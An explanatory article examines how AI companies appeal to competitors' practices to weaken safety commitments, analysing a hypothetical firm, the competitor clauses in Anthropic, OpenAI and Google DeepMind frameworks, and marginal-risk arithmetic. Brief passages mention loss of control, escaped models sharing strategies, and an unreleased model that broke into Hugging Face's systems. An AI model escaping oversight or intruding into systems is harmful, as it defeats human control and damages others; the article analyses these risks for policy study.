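# Appeals to Industry Standard Practice as a Justification for Weakening Safety Commitments

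## What is an appeal to industry standard practice?

An appeal to industry standard practice is an argument that defends what a company does by pointing to what other companies in its field do. Businesses have used it to defend their practices on mortgages, medicines and social media feeds, and companies that build advanced AI systems now use it too. It matters most when a company uses it to loosen a safety commitment, which is a public promise to test, disclose, secure or hold back a product in stated circumstances.

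In a hypothetical case, an AI company called Larch promises the public that it will test every new model for dangerous abilities for 30 days before release. A year later, it cuts the period to 10 days. When reporters ask why, the chief executive replies that Larch's competitors test for 10 days.

That reply sounds like one argument, but it could be any of four:

1. Everyone does it, so it is acceptable.
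2. Doing more would put us at a disadvantage.
3. Our restraint would not reduce the total harm.
4. We meet the recognised standard.

People often run these together, because the same fact about competitors seems to support them all. Yet each needs different things to be true.

### What each argument needs

The claim that 10 days of testing is acceptable because everyone tests for 10 is a moral claim that rests on a factual one, that nearly all of Larch's competitors test for 10 days and for the same dangers. Plenty of widespread conduct is bad, so a practice isn't acceptable just because it is common, and business ethicists who defend the argument attach conditions to it. Its most promising version treats common practice as evidence. If five companies each studied the question and concluded that 10 days catches the serious problems, their agreement gives Larch some evidence that it does.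 If four of them copied the first, Larch has only one company's judgment to go on, and if that company picked 10 days to meet a launch date, the shared practice isn't evidence that 10 days is enough. Larch also promised to test for 30 days, so testing for 10 breaks a promise that its competitors never made.

The complaint about disadvantage can be true even if 10 days is plainly too few. It holds only if the extra 20 days would cause Larch a real loss of customers, investment or staff, if that loss would outweigh the protection the extra days provide, and if Larch has no cheaper way to avoid it, such as hiring more testers or starting earlier. Careful developers do face a disadvantage. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that they spend more on safety while less cautious developers can make similar claims for less, since buyers have no good way to tell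 them apart. However, *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) points out that a reputation for safety can attract customers and staff, and that a company with strong precautions has a head start when regulation comes. A loss to Larch also doesn't by itself give anyone else a reason to accept less testing. The chief executive has to add that if Larch falls behind, a less careful company will take its place, which is a claim about total harm.

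Suppose a competitor sells a model that will help anyone write malicious software. Larch might say that its own marginal risk, the risk its product adds to what is already on sale, is close to zero. Williams and colleagues explain that this holds only if the competitor's model is as capable and as poorly protected as Larch believes, people who want to do harm know about it and can easily switch to it, and they would gain nothing from using both models together. A simpler problem in Larch's case is that testing looks for faults in Larch's own model. If a test on day 17 would have revealed that the model gives dangerous medical advice, Larch releases a new fault by stopping on day 10, however briefly its competitors test. The argument is much better suited to defending the sale of an ability that others already sell than to defending a cut in testing.

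Larch can claim to meet a recognised standard only if someone can name the written standard, show that it covers this kind of test on this kind of product, and show that Larch complies. Even then, compliance excuses Larch only if the standard is demanding enough, and it does not replace Larch's promise of 30 days with a promise to meet the standard.

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is a voluntary code that companies can use to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. It gives at least 20 business days as an example of a suitable period for evaluating a model for most of the large-scale risks it covers. Larch's old promise of 30 calendar days, or 20 to 22 business days, roughly matched that figure. Its new practice of 10 calendar days, or six to eight business days, falls well short of it, whatever its competitors do.

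### Three meanings of "standard"

Much of the confusion comes from the word "standard", which can mean average practice, best practice or a written rule.

Average practice is what companies in a field typically do, but even "typically" can mean different things. Suppose the chief executive was speaking loosely, and Larch's four competitors in fact test for 10, 10, 25 and 40 days. The most common figure is 10, the median is 17.5 and the mean is just over 21. The claim "Our competitors test for 10 days" would then be true of only two of the four.

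Best practice is what the most careful companies do, or what informed people agree works best. In the European Commission's code, it means the methods that AI developers themselves accept as best for assessing and reducing risk at a given time. The drafters used a separate term, "state of the art", for the forefront of research and technology beyond those methods. The Future Society's *Determining the State of the Art in General-Purpose AI Risk Management* (2026) says the difference is that developers validate best practice, while the wider community of experts validates the state of the art. Under this definition, best practice would become weaker if every developer came to accept less.

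In the strict sense, a standard is a document "established by consensus and approved by a recognized body". International standards bodies use this definition, which appears in Electropedia's entry *standard* (2013). An unwritten habit does not qualify, however common it is. The European code is a borderline case. Expert working groups drafted it and the Commission released it, but companies choose whether to sign. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, nonetheless describes the code's safety chapter as "a minimum standard of practice".

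An industry's average practice can fall far short of its best. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2026) scored the published safety policies of 12 AI companies against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. The median company scored 18%, and the best scored 34%. A hypothetical company that matched the best policy on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median. On governance, which covers who makes safety decisions and who checks them, the median was 20% and the hypothetical company's score was 75%. These scores measure written policies rather than conduct, and other assessors might choose other criteria. Still, a company with the median score could truthfully call its policy "industry standard" while promising about a third of what it could promise by borrowing from its peers.

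Here is how a speaker slides from one meaning to another:

- Our competitors test for 10 days, so 10 days is the industry standard.
- Responsible companies meet the industry standard.
- So a company that tests for 10 days is responsible.

The first line is true only if "standard" means average practice, while the second is plausible only if it means best practice or a sound written rule. No single meaning makes both lines true, so the conclusion does not follow. This can happen without anyone lying. An engineer can say "standard" to mean "usual", a press officer can repeat it, and the public can take it to mean "approved". Asking who wrote the standard and how many days it requires usually shows which meaning is intended.

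### Safety frameworks and the Seoul promises

Larch stands in for a frontier AI company, one that builds the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best models keep improving, so Brundage and colleagues count a model as frontier if its performance is no more than a year behind the best available. Stelling and colleagues put Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI in the leading group.

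Since September 2023 these companies and some others have published safety frameworks, which are policies that set out which model capabilities require which safeguards. A safeguard is any measure that reduces the chance or size of harm, such as a filter on the model's answers or a locked server room. The core of a framework is a rule that if a model reaches a capability threshold, the company must have stronger safeguards in place before it goes further. The company chooses the threshold, such as the point at which a model could give real help to a novice trying to make a biological weapon, and describes how it will test for that ability.

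Safety frameworks became an industry-wide promise in May 2024, when the British and South Korean governments announced at an AI summit in Seoul that 16 companies, including Amazon, Google, OpenAI, Samsung and China's Zhipu, had each agreed to publish one before the next summit, in France. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) preserves the text, in which the companies promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would become intolerable and to explain how they would stay below them. "In the extreme", they would not develop or deploy a model at all if no safeguard could keep the risk below the threshold. They also committed to implementing "current best practices" and taking account of international standards, but the text does not mention average practice.

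Four more companies joined later. Twelve companies in all had published frameworks when METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, wrote *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. By October 2025, Williams and colleagues had counted thirteen organisations with frameworks. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* still lists six signatories without a framework, including Mistral AI and Zhipu.

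These were voluntary promises. According to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), the companies revise their commitments unilaterally and have no forum in which they must justify their safety decisions. Law has begun to change that in some places. Companies that sign the European code must give their frameworks to the EU's AI Office. California's SB-53 requires large frontier developers to publish theirs and sets fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a company's own framework, although Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation remains unclear.

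### Why outsiders struggle to check

The promises at stake concern disclosure, testing and security, and each is hard to verify for its own reasons.

A company that commits to disclosure promises to publish certain facts, usually in a system card, its report on a model's tests, risks and safeguards. Readers can check whether the card exists and what it contains, but not what the company left out. Brundage and colleagues write that public information rarely reveals the precise conditions of a test, or whether the company softened or withheld bad results. Some omissions are legitimate. Explaining exactly how a model could help someone make a weapon would itself help them, and the Seoul signatories exempted information that would increase risk, along with some commercial secrets. But outsiders can't tell legitimate omissions from those that merely suit the company.

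The number of days spent testing a model looks easy to check, but it is a weak measure of how much the testing can reveal. One tester working for 30 days may find less than 20 specialists find in 10 days. A tester who can reach the model only through its safety filters learns less about what it could do without them. The European Commission's code therefore also calls for evaluators to have enough staff and computing power, and access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. Outsiders seldom learn whether a company has provided these things. Companies that invite independent testers typically do so under private contracts, and can influence what the testers examine, when they examine it and what they publish.

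Security promises mostly concern a model's weights, the numbers that training produces. Anyone who steals them can run a copy of the model without the owner's controls. Public evidence is scarcest for these promises, partly because a company can't describe its defences in detail without helping attackers. And if no theft is known, the defences may be strong, or a theft may have gone unnoticed.

Larch faces the same obstacles when it looks at its competitors. They may keep quiet about their safeguards for commercial or security reasons, and, as Williams and colleagues observe, a model's behaviour may not reveal what its maker did before release. So before considering any of the four arguments, someone should ask how Larch knows that the others test for 10 days, as its chief executive claims.

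### When competitors are not the reason

A company can also weaken a commitment for reasons that have nothing to do with competitors. Larch may find, after a year of records, that no test after day 10 found anything new. Its engineers may have automated the work, so that the same tests now take a third of the time. Or new evidence may show that the threat that prompted the 30-day period was much less likely than everyone feared. These would be good reasons for a shorter period even if every competitor tested for 40 days. A rough test of whether a change relies on industry practice is whether Larch would have made it even if its competitors had been more careful than Larch. If not, the case for the change depends on one or more of the four arguments.

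The wording of the original promise also matters. Larch made a unilateral commitment, which holds regardless of what competitors do. Some real frameworks contain a competitor clause, which makes a company's safeguards depend on those of its competitors. A company that invokes such a clause is using an exception it announced in advance.

Outsiders can apply the test only if companies give their reasons. Without them, outsiders can't easily tell whether a company has learned something or simply lowered its standards. Frameworks change often, and METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's since September 2023. The Seoul signatories promised to explain such changes publicly, and signatories of the European code must attach a changelog to every update, describing how and why the framework changed. Stelling and colleagues found that xAI and Google DeepMind had both loosened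 parts of their frameworks during 2025 without clear justification, whereas Anthropic published extensive reasoning when, in 2026, it removed its unilateral commitment to pause. They caution that a change in a public document may not reflect a change in what the company does.

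## What do AI companies' safety policies say about matching competitors?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each published a safety framework with a clause that lets the company weaken its safeguards in response to competitors. The clauses differ in what must happen first, what evidence the company needs, whether it must tell the public, and how far it may go. The usual reasoning is that once a competitor has created a danger, one company's restraint does little to reduce it. None of the clauses relies on the idea that a practice is acceptable because it is common.

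### Anthropic's exceptions, 2023 to 2025

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy set out AI Safety Levels (ASLs), sets of safeguards that become stricter as models become more capable. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level.

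That version allowed an exception in an "extreme emergency". Anthropic's example was a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that it was about to cause a global catastrophe that AI could help prevent. Anthropic might then loosen its restrictions substantially, but only in consultation with governments, and it would make its case publicly as far as it could.

In October 2024 Anthropic replaced this exception with a much broader one, in a footnote. The new exception applied if another developer had passed a capability threshold, or was about to, without safeguards equivalent to Anthropic's, and this posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic might then lower its own safeguards, on the grounds that its models would add little to the danger. If it did, it would acknowledge the overall risk from AI systems, including its own, and work hard to persuade the US government to regulate.

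So an ordinary competitor could now trigger an exception that Anthropic had first illustrated with a rogue state. In 2023 Anthropic imagined loosening its rules to help stop a catastrophe, but in 2024 it imagined doing so because keeping them would make little difference. It also dropped its promise to consult governments first.

The main text of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), version 2.2, still begins by calling the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risk acceptable. Read alone, that sentence suggests that the commitment doesn't depend on what competitors do.

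### The rewrite of February 2026

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the general promise to pause. It separately listed the safeguards Anthropic planned to adopt whatever other companies did and more ambitious ones that Anthropic thought would keep catastrophic risk low if the whole industry adopted them. Anthropic wrote of the more ambitious safeguards that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

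The gap between the lists depends on the danger. For models that could help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic promises to keep its ASL-3 protections or better ones. ASL-3 includes controls against the theft of model weights and filters that block dangerous requests. Anthropic expects these protections to meet its own recommendation for the industry.

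The gap is wider for models that could replace the rare experts needed to develop new weapons of this kind. Anthropic plans to extend protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more types of misuse, and to advise policymakers on detecting the threats. It recommends that the industry also adopt security at roughly the second-highest of five levels defined by RAND, an American research institute. For models that could automate AI research itself, Anthropic lists several projects of its own but says it can't guarantee safety on its own. The rewrite therefore changed the policy least for dangers that Anthropic already had safeguards against, and most for more capable models.

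Anthropic blamed a collective action problem, in which everyone would be better off if all held back but nobody gains by holding back alone. It argued that if one developer paused to improve its safeguards while others carried on with weak ones, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research and influence policy. Anthropic said this situation "has not yet arisen" but was likely enough to prepare for. The same words appear in version 3.4, which took effect in July 2026 and was still current on Anthropic's policy page on 2 December.

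Anthropic's announcement of the rewrite did not claim that any competitor had triggered the 2024 exception either. The company used its ordinary power to amend the policy. Under the current version, the board holds that power but must consult the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outsiders that helps choose the directors. So even a carefully worded competitor clause limits a company only until the company changes it.

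### The three scenarios in Appendix A

What replaced the old exception is an appendix called "Commitments Related to Competitors". Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, lists three scenarios there:

1. **Anthropic is in the lead.** It has a highly capable model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. Anthropic must then have a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk. It will delay development and deployment until it has one, or until it no longer believes that it has a significant lead.
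2. **Competitors have strong safety measures.** Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument of that kind. Anthropic must then match or exceed their overall level of protection, and delay until it can.
3. **A competitor has found a better safeguard.** Anthropic has strong evidence that the safeguard is a significant improvement on its own, and could adopt it at a similar or lower cost. It must make a significant effort to match the result, but need not delay anything.

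The first two scenarios apply only to "highly capable" models. Anthropic counts a model as highly capable if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress has doubled in speed and automation is plausibly a large part of the reason. Appendix A never requires a delay for models that meet neither condition.

Even above it, there is a large gap. Suppose that Anthropic and two competitors all have highly capable models, and one of the competitors can't show that its model is safe. The first scenario doesn't apply because Anthropic isn't in the lead, and the second doesn't apply because one competitor is careless. Anthropic might have to copy a good, cheap safeguard from the careful competitor, but the appendix wouldn't require it to wait. Anthropic gave a similar situation as its reason for the rewrite.

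The burden of proof has also moved. Under the 2024 clause, Anthropic's safeguards stayed in force unless it concluded that a competitor was being dangerously careless. Under Appendix A, Anthropic has a duty to delay only when it has good evidence that it is ahead or that its competitors are careful. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether a scenario applies and will have to use its judgment. If competitors say little about their safeguards, Anthropic is now less likely to have to delay, whereas under the 2024 clause it would have found it harder to justify loosening its own safeguards.

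Anthropic did add duties of disclosure. It publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, and promises to acknowledge when its models pose a significant absolute risk, even if their marginal risk is small. If it concludes that the industry-wide risk is high and goes ahead partly because its own marginal risk is low, the report must cover:

- how Anthropic's models and safeguards compare with those of its competitors,
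- how that comparison affected its assessment of the risk,
- what benefits it sees in continuing, and
- what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

If marginal risk is a major factor in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the report. Otherwise the chief executive and the official in charge of the policy can approve it. These rules make it harder for Anthropic to quietly rely on its competitors' behaviour, but they don't limit how much extra risk it can accept.

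Anthropic may also do more than the appendix calls for. In April 2026 it revised the text to clarify that it could still pause whenever it saw fit. In November it paused the general release of new frontier models, as Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

### Anthropic's case for the change

When Anthropic (2026) announced version 3.0 of its safety policy, it said the old policy's ASL-3 standard had pushed its engineers to build better filters, and that it had put the safeguards into use in May 2025 at a reasonable cost. It also said that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of the first version, and that laws such as California's SB-53 had since begun to require them.

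Anthropic had also hoped that when a model crossed one of its capability thresholds, the company would show its evidence to governments and other developers, who would then act too. But Anthropic often couldn't tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing didn't show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more. The results were ambiguous, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

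Governments had also moved more slowly than Anthropic hoped, and had turned their attention to competitiveness and growth. The strictest safeguards looked unachievable for any company acting alone. Anthropic cited RAND's highest security level, which is designed to withstand the top-priority operations of the world's most capable hackers. RAND had described that level as "currently not possible" and said it would probably require help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have defined its higher ASLs to be easy to meet, but it thought this would defeat their purpose.

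Much of this has nothing to do with careless competitors. Biological tests would be just as ambiguous, and RAND's highest level just as hard to reach, if every other developer were cautious. These problems are reasons to rewrite the thresholds and seek help from governments. To justify dropping its promise to pause, Anthropic must also claim that a pause would do no good while others carried on. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, made that claim to *Time* magazine in February 2026, saying that it wouldn't help anyone for Anthropic to stop training models and that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors raced ahead.

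Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, offered another defence. He argued that if a hard threshold forces the company to stop whenever a model is judged "dangerous", everyone involved has a reason to find the model less capable than it is when the evidence is unclear. They should assess the model more honestly if their verdict doesn't automatically force a stop.

There is some evidence of the conditions that would create this pressure. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic (2026) announced that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research. It admitted that ruling this out was getting harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like. That doesn't show that anyone distorted the result, and Anthropic voluntarily published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model. Anthropic's own account of the biological tests also suggests otherwise,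 since it adopted the stricter safeguards when it was unsure whether its models had crossed a threshold. But those safeguards were practical to adopt, so this doesn't show what Anthropic would have done if the only alternative had been to stop.

It's also unclear whether the rewrite removes the pressure. Anthropic still decides whether a model is "highly capable", and that decision can still trigger a delay under Appendix A, as well as an outside review if the published Risk Report leaves out too much. By July 2026 Anthropic had revised the definition twice, and it conceded that the threshold had "proven difficult to operationalize". In the July revision, it clarified that a dramatic boost from AI tools would not count if the overall pace of progress stayed constant or slowed. There may be good technical reasons for that choice. But if the worry is that a company can't judge its own models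 fairly when the result has serious consequences for it, having someone else make the judgment would address that more directly than reducing the consequences.

### Was the old promise binding?

Critics of the rewrite say that Anthropic had led its employees and the public to believe that the promise to pause was binding. Karnofsky partly agrees in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), his personal defence of the change, where he writes that it had been easy to get the impression that Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast". But he points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy, and that every version had warned that the company might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones.

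He is right about the text, which had contained some such exception since 2023. Anyone who read the whole policy could have found it. But Anthropic emphasised the commitment more than the exception. It put "a public commitment not to train or deploy" in the opening lines and the 2024 exception in a footnote. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, had defended policies of this type in an October 2023 essay called *RSPs are pauses done right*. Someone deciding whether to work for Anthropic, or whether voluntary promises made a law less urgent, could reasonably have relied on that description.

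The old warnings also don't fully support Karnofsky's defence. They described particular circumstances in which Anthropic might loosen its safeguards, and the company didn't claim to be in those circumstances when it dropped the promise. It could therefore rely only on its general power to amend the policy, and it can't also cite the exception as proof that it kept its word.

Anthropic can fairly reply that it changed the policy early and openly, before it reached the levels it expected to be unable to manage alone. That is better than announcing a change when a model reaches those levels. But it also means Anthropic withdrew the promise before it became hard to keep, and a safety commitment is most useful to outsiders when it is hard to keep.

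Part of the disagreement is about whether to judge Anthropic against its competitors or against the size of the danger. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows the industry closely, argues that a company can be the best of the available alternatives and still fall short of what the situation requires.

### OpenAI's "marginal risk" section

OpenAI added its competitor clause to its *Preparedness Framework* in April 2025. The framework covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI systems that speed up AI research, and sets two capability thresholds for each. A model at the High level significantly increases the risk of severe harm through an existing route, while a model at the Critical level could open up an unprecedented one. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic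 damage.

The section headed "Marginal risk" deals with a competitor that releases a High or Critical system without safeguards comparable to OpenAI's. OpenAI may then adjust its own safeguards in that area, but it isn't obliged to. It must first "rigorously confirm" that the release has happened. Then it must:

- judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm,
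- publicly acknowledge that it is making the adjustment,
- keep its safeguards "more protective than the other AI developer", and
- share information that supports the claim to be more protective.

OpenAI presents the rule about staying more protective as a way to avoid a race to the bottom. Of these clauses, only this one explicitly requires the company to remain more careful than the competitor it is responding to. How much it requires depends on the competitor. If another developer publishes the weights of a dangerous model with no protection, almost any filter would leave OpenAI "more protective". The only real limit would then be the rule against meaningfully increasing overall risk, and OpenAI itself judges whether it has met that rule.

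To apply the rule, OpenAI would also have to find out how well a competitor protects its models, which is no easier for OpenAI than for Larch. OpenAI doesn't say what would count as rigorous confirmation.

Under a less prominent passage in the same framework, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel, takes into account the "baseline risk from other deployments" in ordinary decisions about whether a model's safeguards are sufficient. It estimates this risk from other companies' models that have crossed the same thresholds, and from any public evidence of how those companies protect them. The passage contains none of the conditions in the marginal risk section, so the panel could accept weaker safeguards because of a competitor's release without OpenAI announcing an "adjustment". Elsewhere in the framework, OpenAI promises to publish its reasons for major deployments, which might reveal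 such a decision, but it allows itself to summarise or redact them.

### Google DeepMind and the others

Google DeepMind's clause, in the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, is the vaguest of the three. The company described its safeguards as recommendations for the industry and said they would protect society only if all relevant developers adopted similar ones. It warned that its own adoption might depend on whether others did the same. It didn't say how many others would have to do so, how it would check, or whether it would announce a decision to hold back.

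DeepMind published a new version of its safety policy in September 2025. It didn't clearly justify the ways it loosened the policy that year, so outsiders can't tell whether competitors influenced those changes.

| Clause | Trigger | Proof required | Public notice | Lower limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2023 | Reckless development about to cause a global catastrophe | No standard of proof; consult governments | Make the case publicly as far as possible | None stated |
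| Anthropic, October 2024 | A developer passes or nears a threshold without equivalent safeguards, creating serious risk | None stated | Acknowledge the overall risk and press for US regulation | None stated |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Works in reverse: Anthropic must delay if it leads or if its closest competitors are careful | Clear or strong evidence before the duty applies | Explain any reliance on marginal risk when industry-wide risk is high | Anthropic's own plan, including ASL-3 protections or better |
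| OpenAI, April 2025 | A competitor releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards | Rigorous confirmation | Acknowledge the adjustment | More protective than that competitor, with no meaningful rise in overall risk |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Other developers don't adopt similar safeguards | None stated | None stated | None stated |

The frameworks that Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published in early 2025 took competitors into account indirectly, by comparing a new model with what people could already do without it. Meta's highest risk level was for models that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. Microsoft considered how much a model would add to existing tools, including models that anyone can download. Amazon's threshold for weapons depended on what a model would add to publicly available research and tools.

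A comparison like this can have the same effect as a competitor clause. Suppose a model would give a novice real help with a biological weapon, but a competitor released an equally helpful model last month. If the competitor's model counts as an existing tool, the new one adds little and may not cross the threshold that triggers the company's strictest safeguards. The company would then need no exception to release the model without them.

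If a company compares its model with a baseline from a fixed date, competitors can't change that baseline by releasing dangerous models. OpenAI's threshold for helping novices make biological weapons uses the tools available in 2021 as the baseline, and for its threshold on new weapons, Anthropic suggests a world with only the best AI models of 2023. Both companies can still take competitors into account later, when they choose safeguards or decide whether to go ahead, but they first have to acknowledge that the model is dangerous.

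### Has any company used its clause?

As of early December 2026, no company appears to have publicly invoked a competitor clause. This is stronger evidence that OpenAI hasn't used its clause than that the others haven't used theirs, because OpenAI promised to acknowledge any adjustment under its marginal risk section. Google DeepMind made no such promise in its February 2025 clause, so it could have held back a safeguard because of its competitors without telling anyone.

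OpenAI's best opportunity to use its clause came with Astra. *Path to Astra*, which OpenAI published on 1 September 2026, announced that Astra was the company's first model to reach the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. OpenAI said the model needed stronger safeguards, and it didn't lower its requirements to match anyone else's.

Astra also exposed a gap in the framework. The critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* observed that in 2025 OpenAI had not worked out which safeguards a Critical model would need. Its rule was to halt further development until it had specified them, and it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI announced on 18 August that it was rewriting the framework. Its reasons were that Astra might have reached the Critical threshold and that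 another unreleased model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Neither reason concerns competitors' safeguards.

OpenAI doesn't appear to have issued the new framework yet, and it assessed Astra under the existing one. On 28 September, OpenAI published early guidelines for documenting the safety of training runs in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, and wrote that it was still "working on a framework to codify these practices". Until the new framework appears, the marginal risk section of April 2025 remains OpenAI's stated position on when it may lower its own safeguards in response to a less careful competitor.

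## Does matching a less careful competitor leave total risk unchanged?

Anthropic's 2024 exception and OpenAI's marginal risk section rest on much the same reasoning. Larch could use it to defend removing the filters that stop its model from writing malicious software:

1. A competitor already offers a model that is just as good at writing malicious software and has weaker safeguards.
2. Anyone our filters stop will use the competitor's model instead.
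3. So removing our filters adds little to the total harm.

Even a sound version of the argument would show only that Larch's marginal risk is close to zero. The absolute risk could still be very high if the competitor's model is dangerous enough. The argument also covers only people who set out to do harm. It doesn't apply to someone who gets bad medical advice from Larch's model, because that person wasn't looking for the most dangerous model available.

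### Three judgements a company has to make

Williams and colleagues point out that a company relying on this argument must judge how capable the competitor's model is, how well the competitor protects it, and how weakening its own safeguards would affect total risk.

Companies struggle to judge even their own models' capabilities, as the ambiguous results of Anthropic's biological tests showed. Larch would know far less about a competitor's model. It might rely on system cards and press releases, which can exaggerate a model's abilities or report tests that Larch can't compare with its own. Companies sometimes cooperate on evaluations, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2025, and that could help.

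Larch could also underestimate the competitor's safeguards. Some are hidden from outsiders, and two companies can get equal protection from different methods, so the absence of a filter like Larch's doesn't prove that the competitor is careless. Williams and colleagues add that companies seem to lack rigorous ways of measuring how well their own safeguards work, let alone anyone else's.

To judge the effect on total risk, Larch must decide how large an increase would matter, which safeguards it could weaken, and by how much. If it had an 80% chance of getting each judgement right, and its errors were independent, it would have only a 51% chance of getting all three right. Its errors may also be biased towards weakening safeguards. Weaker safeguards save Larch money and time, so it has an incentive to believe that its competitor's model is capable and poorly protected.

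### Misuse: who would switch?

Suppose that 1,000 people a year try to get malicious software from Larch's model, and its filters stop all of them. If 60% know about the competitor's model, and half of those would switch to it, 300 people get the software anyway. Removing the filters would let the other 700 get it too.

| Know of the competitor's model | Would switch, if they know | Get help anyway | Extra people helped if Larch removes its filters |
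|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 50% | 300 | 700 |
| 90% | 90% | 810 | 190 |
| 99% | 99% | 980 | 20 |

In general, the number of extra people helped is N × b × (1 − k × s), where N is the number who try, b is the share that Larch's filters stop, k is the share who know of the alternative, and s is the share of that group who would switch to it. If the filters stopped only half the attempts, the 700 in the top row would fall to 350. So a company has a better case for dropping its filters if they work poorly.

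Williams and colleagues doubt that k and s are always high. People who want to do harm may not know which model is most dangerous and may use the most famous one instead. Switching is probably easy in most cases, but moving from a company-hosted model to one that users must run themselves can take computing power and skill.

The people who wouldn't switch are probably less skilled and less determined than those who would. That helps Larch's case somewhat, since each is less likely to succeed. But some thresholds in safety frameworks exist because a model might help novices do what only experts could do before.

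The formula also assumes that people gain nothing from using both models, which Williams and colleagues consider unlikely because models have different strengths. Suppose either model alone gives a user a 2% chance of a successful attack, and both together give 5%. With Larch's filters in place, the 300 people who switch carry out 6 successful attacks. Without the filters, the other 700 carry out 14 using Larch's model alone, and the 300 carry out 15 using both. The total rises from 6 to 29. If combining the models gave no advantage, it would rise only to 20.

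### Accidents: how many people use the product?

The basic way to calculate harm from accidents is to multiply the harm per user by the number of users. Suppose that Larch has 50 million users and its competitor has 100 million. Each year, Larch's model gives seriously harmful medical advice to one user in a million, and the competitor's less careful model does so to five in a million. There are then 50 cases a year at Larch and 500 at the competitor, or 550 in all.

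If Larch drops to the competitor's standard, its cases rise from 50 to 250 and the total rises from 550 to 750. The competitor's 500 cases don't offset any of the extra 200.

Keeping the safeguards would result in fewer total cases than matching the competitor even if, as Larch might argue, they annoyed some users into leaving for the competitor. If 10% of Larch's users left, the total would be 570 cases, compared with 750 if Larch matched the competitor. Matching would leave the total unchanged only if the safeguards would otherwise drive away all of Larch's users.

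### Loss of control: do the risks add up?

Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down a model. Suppose the competitor's model has a 1% chance of causing such an event, and Larch's safeguards keep its own model's chance to 0.1%. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one event is 1 − (0.99 × 0.999), or about 1.1%. If Larch weakens its safeguards to match the competitor's 1% risk, the chance of at least one event rises to 1 − (0.99 × 0.99), or 1.99%, almost double what it was.

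The risks may not be independent. AI companies use similar technology, so the same hidden fault could affect several models. If the two models would only fail together, a second 1% risk would add nothing to the total. But Williams and colleagues also describe a worse possibility, in which escaped models exchange code or strategies and are more dangerous together than their separate risks suggest.

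Adding a developer makes less difference when the danger is already very high. The forum post *marginal risk is bs* argues against the concept of marginal risk, and a commenter replied with a counterexample in which several developers each have an 80% chance of building an AI capable of killing everyone. The first to succeed determines the outcome, and its system has a 10% chance of being safe. With two developers, the chance of disaster is 96% × 90%, or 86.4%. With three, it is 99.2% × 90%, or 89.3%. The third developer adds less than three percentage points, far less than a third of the total risk.

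The post's author conceded that dividing the total risk by the number of developers had been too simple. But the extra developer's share is small here only because disaster was already very likely, so a company that uses this defense has to admit that it is joining an intolerable situation.

### Which baseline?

Marginal risk is the difference between a model's risk and a baseline, so it depends on which baseline a company chooses. Williams and colleagues describe four possible baselines, including the company's own previous model. Marginal risk is useful because catastrophes are rare and nobody has good data on them, so a company can often estimate how much a model changes a risk more reliably than it can estimate the whole risk.

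Suppose a novice using Larch's new model has a 12% chance of producing working malicious software. The table shows how much risk the model appears to add under each baseline.

| Baseline | Novice's chance of success | Risk the new model appears to add |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 2% | 10 percentage points |
| Best model of 2023 | 3% | 9 points |
| Larch's last model | 8% | 4 points |
| Competitor's model | 11% | 1 point |

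Comparing current risk with a baseline without AI shows everything that AI has contributed. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) does this for nine types of attack, from phishing to espionage, estimating the risk first with no significant use of AI and then with every attacker making full use of it. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) acknowledges that this doesn't work the same way for loss of control. Without AI there is no AI to lose control of, so the marginal risk equals the total risk.

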